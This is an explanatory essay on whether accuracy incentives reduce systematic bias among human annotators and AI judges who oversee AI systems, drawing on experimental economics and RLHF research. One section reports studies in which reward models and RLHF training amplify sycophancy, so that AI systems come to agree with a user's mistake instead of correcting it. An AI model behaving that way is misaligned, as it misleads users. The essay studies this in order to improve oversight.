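# When paying for accuracy fails to remove systematic bias in human and AI overseers

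## What paying for accuracy can change

An accuracy incentive is a payment or other reward that depends on a judgement being correct. Experimental economists routinely pay their subjects this way, on the theory that people who lose money by being wrong will think harder and make fewer mistakes. Accuracy incentives can also be used for overseers, the people or AI models whose verdicts developers use to train, test or check an AI system. They are an obvious way to reduce overseers' mistakes, but how well they work depends on what causes those mistakes.

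### Who oversees AI systems

Many human overseers are annotators whom developers hire through data-work platforms. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that such workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In preference selection, annotators pick the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks, then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called learning from human feedback.

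AI judges, language models that score or compare other models' outputs, now do much of the same work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines them in two roles, supplying the training signal and choosing among finished answers at run time. Debate judges and forecasters are less common overseers. In debate, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. Forecasters state how likely an event is, or how likely a later, more careful verdict is to go one way.

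Most of these arrangements depend on people, since oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026). Models that replace human judges may not reach the same verdicts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that stand in for human preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases when tested on pairs of answers built to isolate one superficial feature at a time.

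### Noise and systematic bias

Noise is error that varies at random from one judgement to the next, while systematic bias is error that leans the same way across judgements or judges. Combining many raters' votes tends to cancel out noise but not a bias the raters share.

If 101 raters independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 55% chance of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time, because random mistakes tend to cancel. If the question is misleading and each rater's chance drops to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Hiring more raters widens the gap. With 1,001 raters, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time on the ordinary question and less than 0.1% of the time on the misleading one.

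An average score can hide systematic bias. Suppose each rater is right 65% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. The average is still 55%, but the panel of 101 now gets nearly all of the first half right and about one in six of the second, for 58% overall instead of 84%.

Designers of oversight schemes face the same asymmetry. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls systematic human error a weak point for debate. AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that a protocol can correct for noise in human answers by sampling enough of them, whereas a systematic error requires it to use different questions.

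Training on biased verdicts makes the bias worse. Reward models can often tolerate much random error in their labels, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that they are likely to learn a consistent bias, such as a preference that moves from 50% to 53%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the mathematics for calculating the effect. If annotators choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 53% of the time, then under the standard Bradley-Terry model of choice, the learned reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for correcting by the log of the odds, ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.12β), where β measures how hard developers push the system towards high reward. A system that began by agreeing half the time agrees 53% of the time at β = 1 and 77% of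 the time at β = 10.

Real reward models show such biases. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As the researchers picked the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, the chosen reply agreed with the error more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

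If paying for accuracy removes only noise, developers could get the same benefit by collecting more verdicts. Removing bias is the harder test for an accuracy incentive.

### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared people on no, low or high performance pay. They included the studies they knew of and every article that varied financial incentives in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998, and they ask readers to treat the result as "an informed essay". The most common finding was that pay had no effect on average performance, though in many of those studies it narrowed the spread of answers.

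Pay did help in a fair number of tasks, and the pattern is informative. These are results from three experiments in the review:

| Task | Without accuracy pay | With accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling items from a list of 28 accounting controls | 9.8 items | 12.0 items |
| Recognising those controls on a new list | 15.8 items | 16.3 items |
| Gap between probability estimates after a high and a low random number | 0.235 | 0.160 |
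| Predicting company bond ratings from three financial measures | 4.64 correct | 5.58 correct |
| Predicting bond ratings with a ready-made rating score as an aid | 6.38 correct | 6.04 correct |

Paid subjects in the accounting experiment worked about three minutes longer. Extra time helps people who are searching their memory recall more, but it does little to help them decide whether an item looks familiar. In the random-number experiment, which measured anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant figure on a later estimate), pay removed about a third of the bias.

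When people rated bonds without a decision aid, paying them improved their accuracy. The aid without pay improved it more, but adding pay to the aid slightly reduced it. In a similar experiment, researchers gave students a formula for predicting which of their peers would win honours. The formula was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned that it was hard to beat, but paid students tended to abandon it and scored lower. Camerer and Hogarth caution that many of the experiments in which pay did harm have unclear methods, and they suggest replicating them.

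Their explanation draws on the economics of production, treating mental effort as labour and know-how (the rules, skills and methods a person brings) as capital. Tasks need different mixes of the two, and in an experiment lasting an hour or two, payment can increase only effort. Effort can sometimes make up for missing know-how. For example, a person looking for the cheapest route through a network can list and compare every path, although someone who knows to work backwards from the destination will find it with far less work. But often effort is not enough, as in one notoriously difficult bidding problem where real money did not improve the typical bid because hardly anyone could work out the right one. Extra effort may also not help when a task is easy. When the stakes rose, people doing simple mental arithmetic showed wider pupils, a physical sign of effort, but got no more answers right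 because they were already near the maximum score.

Two reviews seem to disagree about where pay works best, but much of the difference comes from how they classify tasks. Camerer and Hogarth found the largest effects in judgement and decision tasks, among which they counted recall and clerical work. A later and larger review by Bonner and co-authors, which *Reducing cheap talk?* summarises, covered 131 experiments and concluded that judgement and choice tasks were less likely to benefit than memory, vigilance or clerical tasks. The narrower category is more relevant to oversight, because deciding which of two long answers is sounder has little in common with copying data from one form to another.

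Paying for accuracy can narrow the spread of answers by removing noise, but this can make the panel's verdict worse. On the trap question, each rater was right 45% of the time. If one rater in five had been clicking at random, the other four-fifths were right just under 44% of the time. If pay makes the random clickers read as carefully as everyone else, they fall into the trap as often as everyone else, and the panel's majority goes from being right 16% of the time to about 10%.

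### Has money alone ever removed a bias?

Camerer and Hogarth also made the bolder claim that no replicated study had made violations of rationality disappear purely by raising incentives. They meant patterns of choice that contradict standard economic theory, such as preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down.

Their own tables contain some awkward cases. In one experiment, the rate of the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles, fell from 35% to 15% with real stakes, although chance could plausibly explain the drop. Cox and Grether found that in one type of auction, preference reversals died out over repeated rounds only among subjects playing for money. This is close to a counterexample, but the money worked together with practice, so it does not count as "purely" raising incentives.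 In an earlier experiment by Grether and Plott, pay increased the rate of one kind of reversal from 56% to 70%.

The later evidence mostly concerns the weaker claim that pay shrinks errors. In *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, Yechiam and Zeif pooled studies of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. A 2019 meta-analysis had found no benefit from pay. Yechiam and Zeif compared paid and unpaid groups directly, across 2,836 people, and found a gain of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to lift an average scorer to about the 58th percentile of the unpaid group. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues analysed 1,568 estimates from economics. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found a weak effect in laboratories and an effect of zero or close to it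 in field experiments.

A finding of "no difference" also may not mean that pay had no effect. Camerer and Hogarth concede that counting studies one by one can miss a small effect that a pooled analysis would detect. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, warns that comparing average outcomes under real and hypothetical stakes may not measure what researchers care about. In an anchoring experiment, for example, pay could pull high estimates down and low estimates up by the same amount, which would shrink the bias but leave the overall average unchanged.

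Pay can also reduce one error without correcting a related one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the advice less and answer more accurately, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without the advice.

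The 1999 claim therefore holds as worded, but it doesn't mean that pay has no effect on bias. The evidence for it also comes mostly from studies that paid modest sums. Camerer and Hogarth saw more change when experimenters introduced pay than when they multiplied it, but few researchers could afford very large stakes until a team in Nairobi offered more than a month's income.

### Effort, knowledge and motive

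UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists many ways human judges can introduce systematic error into a training signal, including limited attention, reasoning flaws, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. To predict how paying for accuracy will affect these errors, it is enough to ask whether an overseer is making too little effort, lacks knowledge, or has a motive to give an answer other than the accurate one.

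Paying for accuracy works best when errors come from a lack of effort. *Real incentives really matter* (2026) reports that people work far harder for real payments than for hypothetical ones, even when the hypothetical sums are enormous. An annotator who skims a long answer and misses a false claim in its ninth paragraph may well catch it if offered a bonus. But extra effort helps only if a closer look would reveal the mistake.

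Paying for accuracy does not by itself supply missing knowledge. UK AISI gives the example of people who judge code written by a model and cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. More money leaves them just as unable to tell, and it may push them to override a tool that was doing better than they were. The natural remedies are training, practice or a better method. Camerer and Hogarth allow that experiments may understate the value of pay in ordinary jobs, where people have months to learn.

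Some overseers have a motive to believe or say something other than the truth. In one experiment in the 1999 review, 31% of people said they would buy a product when the question was hypothetical, and 9% bought it when they had to pay. Some of the 31% were presumably being agreeable. Political surveys may have a similar problem with expressive responding, which means giving an answer to show loyalty or feeling rather than to report a belief. Paying for accuracy should work well on people who know the truth but prefer to say something else, because they give up money by doing so. It should do much less for people whose wishes have already shaped their beliefs.

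The same bias in preference data can come from annotators' motives or from their mistaken beliefs. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why annotators favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. The annotators may know the user is wrong but find agreement kinder or more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. A bonus for accuracy could plausibly change the verdicts of annotators who know the user is wrong, but it would give those who share the misconception no reason to change theirs.

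### Paying for a stated probability

An overseer who is 70% sure of something should ideally say so, but a plain bonus for each correct verdict gives no reason to. Scoring rules are designed to give that reason by basing pay on both the stated probability and what turns out to be true. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting maximises expected pay.

The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which builds on the Brier score. Let q be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let y be 1 if it proves true and 0 if it proves false. The Brier score is the squared error, (q − y)², and a simple payment in dollars is

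pay = 1 − (q − y)².

Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects to earn 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² dollars. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q = p. If they believe the probability is 70%, they expect to earn 79 cents by reporting it honestly, 75 cents by reporting 50%, and 70 cents by reporting 100%.

This works because the rule squares the error. A rule that paid 1 minus the unsquared distance between q and y would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect 58 cents for reporting honestly and 70 cents for claiming certainty.

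The quadratic rule's payoff is flat near the top, a weakness that Camerer and Hogarth's framework would predict. Reporting 60% instead of 70% costs one cent on average, so people have little reason to deliberate over the difference. The argument also assumes that people care only about their average pay and understand the rule, and many do not understand it. In 1999, there was little evidence that such payments improve probability judgements. In one experiment, students paid by a scoring rule made smaller errors than unpaid students, but nobody had told the unpaid students about the rule, so the payment may not have caused the difference. Another experiment offered bonuses for accurate probabilities and found no significant improvement.

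A proper scoring rule also doesn't make a person's belief correct. Someone who is 70% sure of claims that prove true only 30% of the time will honestly report 70% and collect 63 cents on average. They can learn from the lost money only if they see their results and can work out what they are doing wrong.

All of this assumes that y is available. In practice, y is a reference answer that someone uses to score the judgement, and it needs a source. UK AISI assumes, in framing its research problem, that an output's quality is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. A commenter on UK AISI's post about debate objected that many of the questions people would want to ask human judges have no source of true answers. The reply was that a larger team with more expertise and time can sometimes supply a better answer. That is true, but such a team is expensive.

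If the reference answer is wrong, an accuracy incentive rewards people for agreeing with it. Suppose a developer uses the majority verdict of the 101 raters as the reference on the trap question, where that majority is right 16% of the time. A rater who knows the correct answer and reports it with full confidence earns 16 cents on average. If she instead gives the correct answer a probability of 16%, she earns 87 cents on average.

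## The Nairobi experiment on very high stakes

Economists have long had a stock reply to laboratory evidence of bias. Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural economics, put it this way in 1986: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this reply in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer a month's income. In 2019 they recruited 1,236 university students and offered about half of them 13,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $130) for a correct answer. The median monthly income in the sample was 12,000 shillings.

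### How the experiment worked

A computer randomly assigned each student two of four well-known biases, and the student answered two questions on each. The first two questions carried no bonus, and students heard about the bonus only after answering them. On the next two, students could earn either 130 shillings, a typical laboratory payment, or 13,000. The experimenters then picked one of these two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right.

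The researchers randomly assigned sessions to the small bonus (636 students) or the large one (600), so the comparison between them is a true experiment. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the unpaid questions always came first, and practice or tiredness could have affected the later answers. The researchers accepted this weakness to put more people in the two paid groups.

Everyone in a session had the same stakes, because the laboratory worried that students would compare payments and feel cheated. The published margins of error allow for each student answering two questions, but not for students in the same session resembling one another, so they may be a little too narrow.

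The students appear to have believed the offer. The laboratory has a strict rule against deceiving participants, and about two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact size of the bonus. They were also about average at this kind of problem. Without a bonus, they got 34% of the Cognitive Reflection Test questions right, compared with 36% for the same questions across 118 studies, mostly of Americans and Europeans.

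### The four tasks

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' rule divides the true positives by all the positives:

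P(cancer given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%.

Most people give a much higher figure, and someone who ignores the base rate altogether says 80%. The calculation is easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer. Each student saw two problems, one about mammograms and one about breath tests for drunk drivers. One problem was in percentages and the other was in counts with a diagram. To win the bonus, students had to come within two points of the right answer.

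The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who reviews alarms from an automated monitor. If serious misbehaviour is rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor is fairly accurate.

The second task was the Wason selection task, which tests whether people can work out what evidence would disprove a rule. A friend claims that in his deck, every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the students had to choose which to turn over to check the claim. Only an even card with a brown side breaks the rule, so the correct cards are the 8 and the brown one. Nearly a third of the students chose the 8 and the green card, although nothing on the back of a green card could prove the friend wrong. The students also saw a familiar version with the same logic, in which they had to enforce a drinking age of 18 and the cards showed beer,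 soda, age 16 and age 25. The correct cards there are beer and age 16.

The third task used two puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10.

The last task measured anchoring. Students used a digit of their phone number and their year of birth to produce an arbitrary number, either about 20 or about 80. They then said whether some quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and estimated the quantity themselves.

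### Longer thinking, similar answers

The large bonus made students spend 39% more time per question than the small bonus did, an average of 72 extra seconds. The increase ranged from 24% on anchoring questions to 52% on base-rate questions stated in counts. The small bonus had no detectable effect on time compared with no bonus.

The extra time did little to improve accuracy. This table shows the share of correct answers, counting a base-rate answer as correct if it came within five points. The last column shows the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gain from replacing the small bonus with the large one.

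| Task | No bonus | 130 shillings | 13,000 shillings | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates in counts | 25% | 25% | 32% | 18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Card task, drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to about 90%. Average earnings imply that students won the large bonus at nearly the same rate as the small one, about 26% compared with about 25%.

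Anchoring did not shrink either. Each extra unit in the arbitrary number raised students' estimates by 0.49 with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. Students who started from 80 therefore gave estimates about 30 higher than students who started from 20, with either bonus. Enke and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 0.17 in the effect per unit, but not a modest improvement.

The experiment gives strong evidence that pay barely helps with abstract problems, but much weaker evidence about familiar ones. The upper limits in the table make a useful effect unlikely on the two abstract tasks. The true gain on the count and drinking-age versions could be as large as the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

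Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test improved by about 0.20 standard deviations from the small bonus to the large one, close to the pooled figure of 0.21 from Yechiam and Zeif. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015) had earlier found no benefit from pay in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, which combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants. But when Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the published version of that dataset and accounted for how much each study paid, both the presence of pay and its size made a significant difference.

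### What researchers expected

Before releasing their results, Enke and colleagues asked for predictions from 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students who had studied experimental economics. The forecasters saw how the Nairobi students had done without a bonus, and the most accurate forecaster won $100.

The forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large bonus to add another 25%. Together, these gains would have raised a 34% score on the Cognitive Reflection Test to about 53%, not far above the actual 48%. Their errors were much larger on the abstract tasks and on anchoring. Across all tasks, 56% of the predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the true average, and nine in ten of those were too high. The forecasters did correctly predict that no bias would disappear.

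People who design oversight schemes may well share this optimism. If specialists in experiments overestimate the effect of a bonus, a developer who pays annotators more and sees them take longer could easily assume their verdicts have improved.

### Why a month's income did so little

Enke and colleagues think the main obstacle was that students lacked a method. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, a simple check exposes the wrong answer. If the ball costs 10 shillings and the bat costs 100 more, the bat costs 110 and the pair costs 120, which is too much. A student who answers 80% to the mammogram question has no similarly simple way to spot the error. Rereading the problem won't help without what the researchers call "the right way of looking at the problem", which here means realising that the 1% matters and knowing how to use it.

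The timing data support this explanation. Among students with the same stakes, an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. At that rate, the 72 seconds that the large bonus added would raise accuracy by about one point. This is only a correlation, and slow students may differ from fast ones in other ways, but it gives little reason to think that another minute or two would have corrected many answers.

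The way a problem was presented affected accuracy far more than pay did. Across all pay levels, students solved 11% of the base-rate problems when the figures were given as percentages and 26% when they were given as counts with a diagram. They solved 14% of the card problems with an abstract rule and 57% of those with a drinking-age rule. A developer who wants better verdicts might therefore gain more by rewriting a confusing question than by raising the bonus.

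However, the evidence against too little effort as the explanation is weaker than it looks. Seventy-two seconds is a small response to a month's income, and the researchers cannot say why students stopped there. Students may have found thinking too much effort, believed that more of it would be useless, or been sure that they were already right. Their confidence hardly changed with the stakes. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence in their Cognitive Reflection Test answers at 6.2 on average, although only 39% of those answers were correct.

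Overconfident people who could find the right answer but see no reason to look may need only a warning that the obvious answer is often wrong, whereas people who lack a method need to be taught one. The experiment did not test such a warning, so it can't separate the two groups.

The experiment also gave students no chance to learn. They answered two paid questions in a single session, without practice or feedback. A student who had heard about the bonus a week in advance could have looked up Bayes' rule or asked a friend. Camerer and Hogarth's point about ordinary jobs, where people have months to build up know-how, applies here. The Nairobi experiment measures how much more people can do with the methods they already have when a lot of money is at stake, but not how hard they would work to learn better ones.

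### Anchoring when people know which way to adjust

Pay reduced the anchoring effect by about a third in one of the older experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, but a far larger bonus in Nairobi had no detectable effect on it. One possible reason is that motivated people want to correct their first guess but don't know in which direction.

The idea grew out of a 2005 finding by Epley and Gilovich that pay moved people further from anchors they had thought of themselves, but not from anchors an experimenter had supplied. Someone asked when George Washington became president, for example, may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forwards from there. Many psychologists concluded that the two kinds of anchor work through different mental processes.

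Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) proposed a simpler explanation in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. People who start from 1776 know the answer must be later, but people who start from an experimenter's number often don't know whether the answer is higher or lower. If they guess "higher", move up a little and then learn that they will be paid for accuracy, they may worry that they have already gone too far.

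To test this, the researchers gave 249 students ten questions with anchors, such as the length of the Mississippi starting from 1,200 or 3,500 miles. They told some students whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, and they offered some a $100 prize for the most accurate set of estimates. They measured anchoring as

(average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor),

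which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move one for one with it. Averaged over students with and without the prize, anchoring was 0.51 when students did not know the direction and 0.32 when they did. The prize made no difference to students who did not know the direction. Among those who did, it reduced anchoring on all ten questions.

In another experiment, Simmons and colleagues had 127 students answer eight questions without pay, then let them revise their answers for a better chance of winning a $50 gift certificate. When the anchor was obviously wrong, such as an average July temperature of 43 °F in Los Angeles, students moved their answers further from it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the anchor was plausible, they moved slightly back towards it, though this shift fell just short of statistical significance.

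Students' own beliefs also fit this explanation. In a separate test without an accuracy prize, 27% of those estimating the distance from Detroit to Phoenix thought they had moved too little from the anchor. Among students whom the researchers had told which way to adjust, 51% thought so. The Nairobi students were mostly in the harder position of the first group, because they had to guess whether an arbitrary number was too high or too low.

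Psychologists still disagree about how anchoring works. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. Another theory treats anchoring as sensible, because people stop adjusting once further thought is no longer worth the effort. That theory predicts less anchoring when errors carry larger penalties, and people did adjust further under larger penalties in experiments that controlled what they knew. Enke and colleagues regard their result as evidence against the theory. Differences in what people knew may again explain the conflict, since most students knew little that would help them answer the Nairobi questions.

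Whichever theory is right, the $100 prize worked only for students who knew whether the initial figure was too high or too low. A reviewer who sees an AI system's estimate before forming their own usually doesn't know this. They may suspect that the estimate is wrong, but a bonus doesn't help them work out in which direction.

### The Linda problem

Results are more encouraging for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people are told that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The longer description can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of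 the students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 experiment chose it.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the question with 361 students in California. Some received $2 for filling in the form, while others received $4 only if they answered correctly. Students worked alone, in pairs or in groups of three, and those in groups could talk before each gave their own answer. These are the error rates:

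| | Flat payment | $4 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

For students working alone, a $4 bonus cut errors by 25 percentage points, more than twice the improvement that a month's income produced on the Cognitive Reflection Test. But the researchers also told the paid students, but not the others, that the question had a correct answer. That hint could explain much of the improvement. Some people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist" because it appears next to an option that mentions feminism, and on that reading the popular answer is not a mistake. Learning that there is a correct answer might prompt them to reread the question as a logic problem.

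The size of the bonus's effect also depended on one word in the description of Linda. When Charness and colleagues removed "single", the error rate among students working alone was 36% without the bonus and 28% with it. The effect was similarly modest in pooled results from experiments with 3,276 people, where on average 45% of unpaid people and 55% of paid people answered correctly. Larger payments worked no better than smaller ones.

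Discussion also helped, though less than it could have. If 58% of people fail alone, and one person who sees the answer can always convince the others, groups of three should fail only about 20% of the time (0.58³). Without a bonus, groups actually failed 26% of the time. With the bonus, the same calculation gives 4%, but groups failed 10% of the time. Evidently, some students did not adopt the right answer even when someone in their group had it.

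Charness and colleagues conclude that economists need not worry much about the conjunction fallacy. That seems too strong, since a third of the paid students still made the error when they answered alone. But many people can overcome this bias when they have a reason to reconsider, probably because the rule is simple and they recognise it once they see it.

### Statements that people have seen before

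People are more likely to believe a statement they have already come across, even if it is false. This tendency could affect annotators, who may read the same false claim in many model outputs.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, showed 321 people on a German campus 60 obscure statements, half of them true, for 1.5 seconds each. One false statement was that Adelaide is Australia's oldest city. The participants then judged whether those statements and 60 new ones were true or false. In the best-paid group, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. The stakes were half as large for a second group, and a third received no bonus.

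Participants called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. Whether a statement was actually true made much less difference, as participants called 59% of the true statements and 55% of the false ones true. The bonus led people to take about half a second longer over each answer, but the planned tests found no significant change in the effect of repetition. In an unplanned comparison, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 12.1 percentage points with the bonus and 13.4 without it. That difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out two people who had answered "false" every time.

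Unpaid participants were right only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, so paying people to try harder to remember the facts could not have achieved much. Participants could still have stopped relying on familiarity. Speckmann and Unkelbach had told them that half of the statements in the first list were true and half were false, so having seen a statement before was no reason to believe it.

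The participants may not have noticed that they were relying on familiarity. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgements. They also cite experiments in which repetition increased belief in statements that contradicted what people already knew, or that the experimenters had told them were false. Someone who mistakes familiarity for knowledge will feel that they are already giving the most accurate answer they can, and a reward for accuracy won't correct that impression.

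### Knowing too much, and judging one's own memory

People who know how something turned out find it hard to predict what a less informed person would think, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber studied it in 1989 by asking people who had seen companies' actual earnings to predict the forecasts of people who had not. When the informed participants traded in a market where their profits depended on those forecasts, the bias was still about half as large as in individual judgements. Besides giving participants a financial motive, the market let traders who saw the mistake profit from it and move prices in the right direction. An annotator who is paid to judge alone has the financial motive but no other traders to correct the mistake.

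This bias could affect people who design oversight tests. Someone who has seen the reference answer may overestimate how easily a judge would spot the error.

*Reducing cheap talk?* (2025) describes two experiments on self-knowledge that paid people for accurately predicting what they would later remember. The results were inconsistent, and at best pay slightly improved people's ability to tell which items they would remember. If the same holds for other kinds of self-knowledge, paying overseers to say when they are unsure may not make them much better at recognizing their uncertainty.

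| Bias | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | 13,000 shillings instead of 130 | No significant change |
| Errors on the card task | 13,000 shillings instead of 130 | No significant change |
| Intuitive errors on the Cognitive Reflection Test | 13,000 shillings instead of 130 | Correct answers rose from 38% to 48% |
| Anchoring, direction unknown | $100 prize for the best estimates | No significant change |
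| Anchoring, direction known | $100 prize for the best estimates | Smaller on all ten questions |
| Conjunction fallacy, working alone | $4 for the right answer, plus a hint that one existed | Errors fell from 58% to 33% |
| Belief in repeated statements | Up to €12 | No significant change in planned tests |
| Curse of knowledge | Trading profits in a market | About half as large |

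## Paying people to set aside politics and wishes

The students in Nairobi had no reason to want the ball to cost 10 shillings, but other people do care which answer is right. A Democrat may want the economy to look weak under a Republican president, and a plaintiff wants the judge to award a large sum. Their errors come partly from what they want, not just from a lack of effort or knowledge. Paying for accuracy often changes what party supporters tell a survey, but it has done little to correct people whose hopes affect their judgment.

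### Party loyalty in answers about the economy

In 1988, the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. Over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats.

Many political scientists took such gaps to mean that the two parties' supporters hold different beliefs about basic facts. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested another explanation, expressive responding, in which people give a more flattering answer than the one they know or could work out. In 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president, they asked nationally representative samples about figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health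 insurance. They offered some respondents $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. A time limit made it hard to look anything up, and the survey had no "don't know" option.

Without pay, 39.6% of party supporters' answers were errors that favored their own side and 28.1% were errors that did not, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With pay, the bias was 6.1 points, a little over half as large. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 points.

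In 2008, the researchers gave another group no money but told them, partly in red text, that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy really mattered. These are the results for that year:

| | No prompt | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that flattered own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors that did not flatter own party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
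| Partisan bias | 9.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |

The appeal reduced the bias about as much as the money did, at almost no cost, but it hardly changed the share of correct answers. Respondents made fewer errors that favored their party and more that did not, so some of them may have corrected for their bias without knowing the right figure. Reducing bias this way is still useful to a developer who combines many verdicts.

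A developer can also reduce partisan bias by balancing the parties among its raters. Suppose supporters of each party lean towards their own side by 11.5 points. An evenly split panel then has no overall lean, while a panel split 80–20 leans 6.9 points towards the majority's side. If pay reduced each side's bias to 6.1 points, the 80–20 panel would still lean by 3.7.

Neutral wording may also help. When the 2008 questions mentioned President Bush, the incentives had about half as much effect, although that difference could be due to chance.

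### Paying people to say "I don't know"

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two similar experiments, one in a large national survey in 2008 and one with online workers in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for answering "don't know". The percentages in the two papers aren't directly comparable because Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which the parties did not differ to begin with.

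An example shows why the second payment helps. Suppose a survey asks a Democrat whether unemployment rose, fell or stayed the same under a Republican president. Saying that it rose gives her satisfaction that she values at 5 cents. If she is 70% sure that it fell, a $1 payment for the correct answer outweighs that satisfaction. But if she has no idea, each answer has a one-in-three chance of winning the dollar. She expects 33 cents from any of them, so the extra 5 cents leads her to say that it rose. If the survey also offers 40 cents for "don't know", she will choose that instead, because her party's answer is worth only 38 cents to her.

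So payments for correct answers mainly affect people who know something, while payments for "don't know" also affect people who don't. This fits the results of Prior and colleagues, whose incentives reduced bias among people who were well informed about politics but made no difference to those with little general knowledge of it. When unpaid, the well informed had shown more bias than others.

Bullock makes a stronger claim in *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*, an article from the policy research institute at his university, Northwestern. He says that when people get even slight encouragement to admit ignorance, "the partisan gap collapses". If he is right, many of the people behind the gap had no real belief about the matter and gave an answer they liked, so they were neither lying nor deluded.

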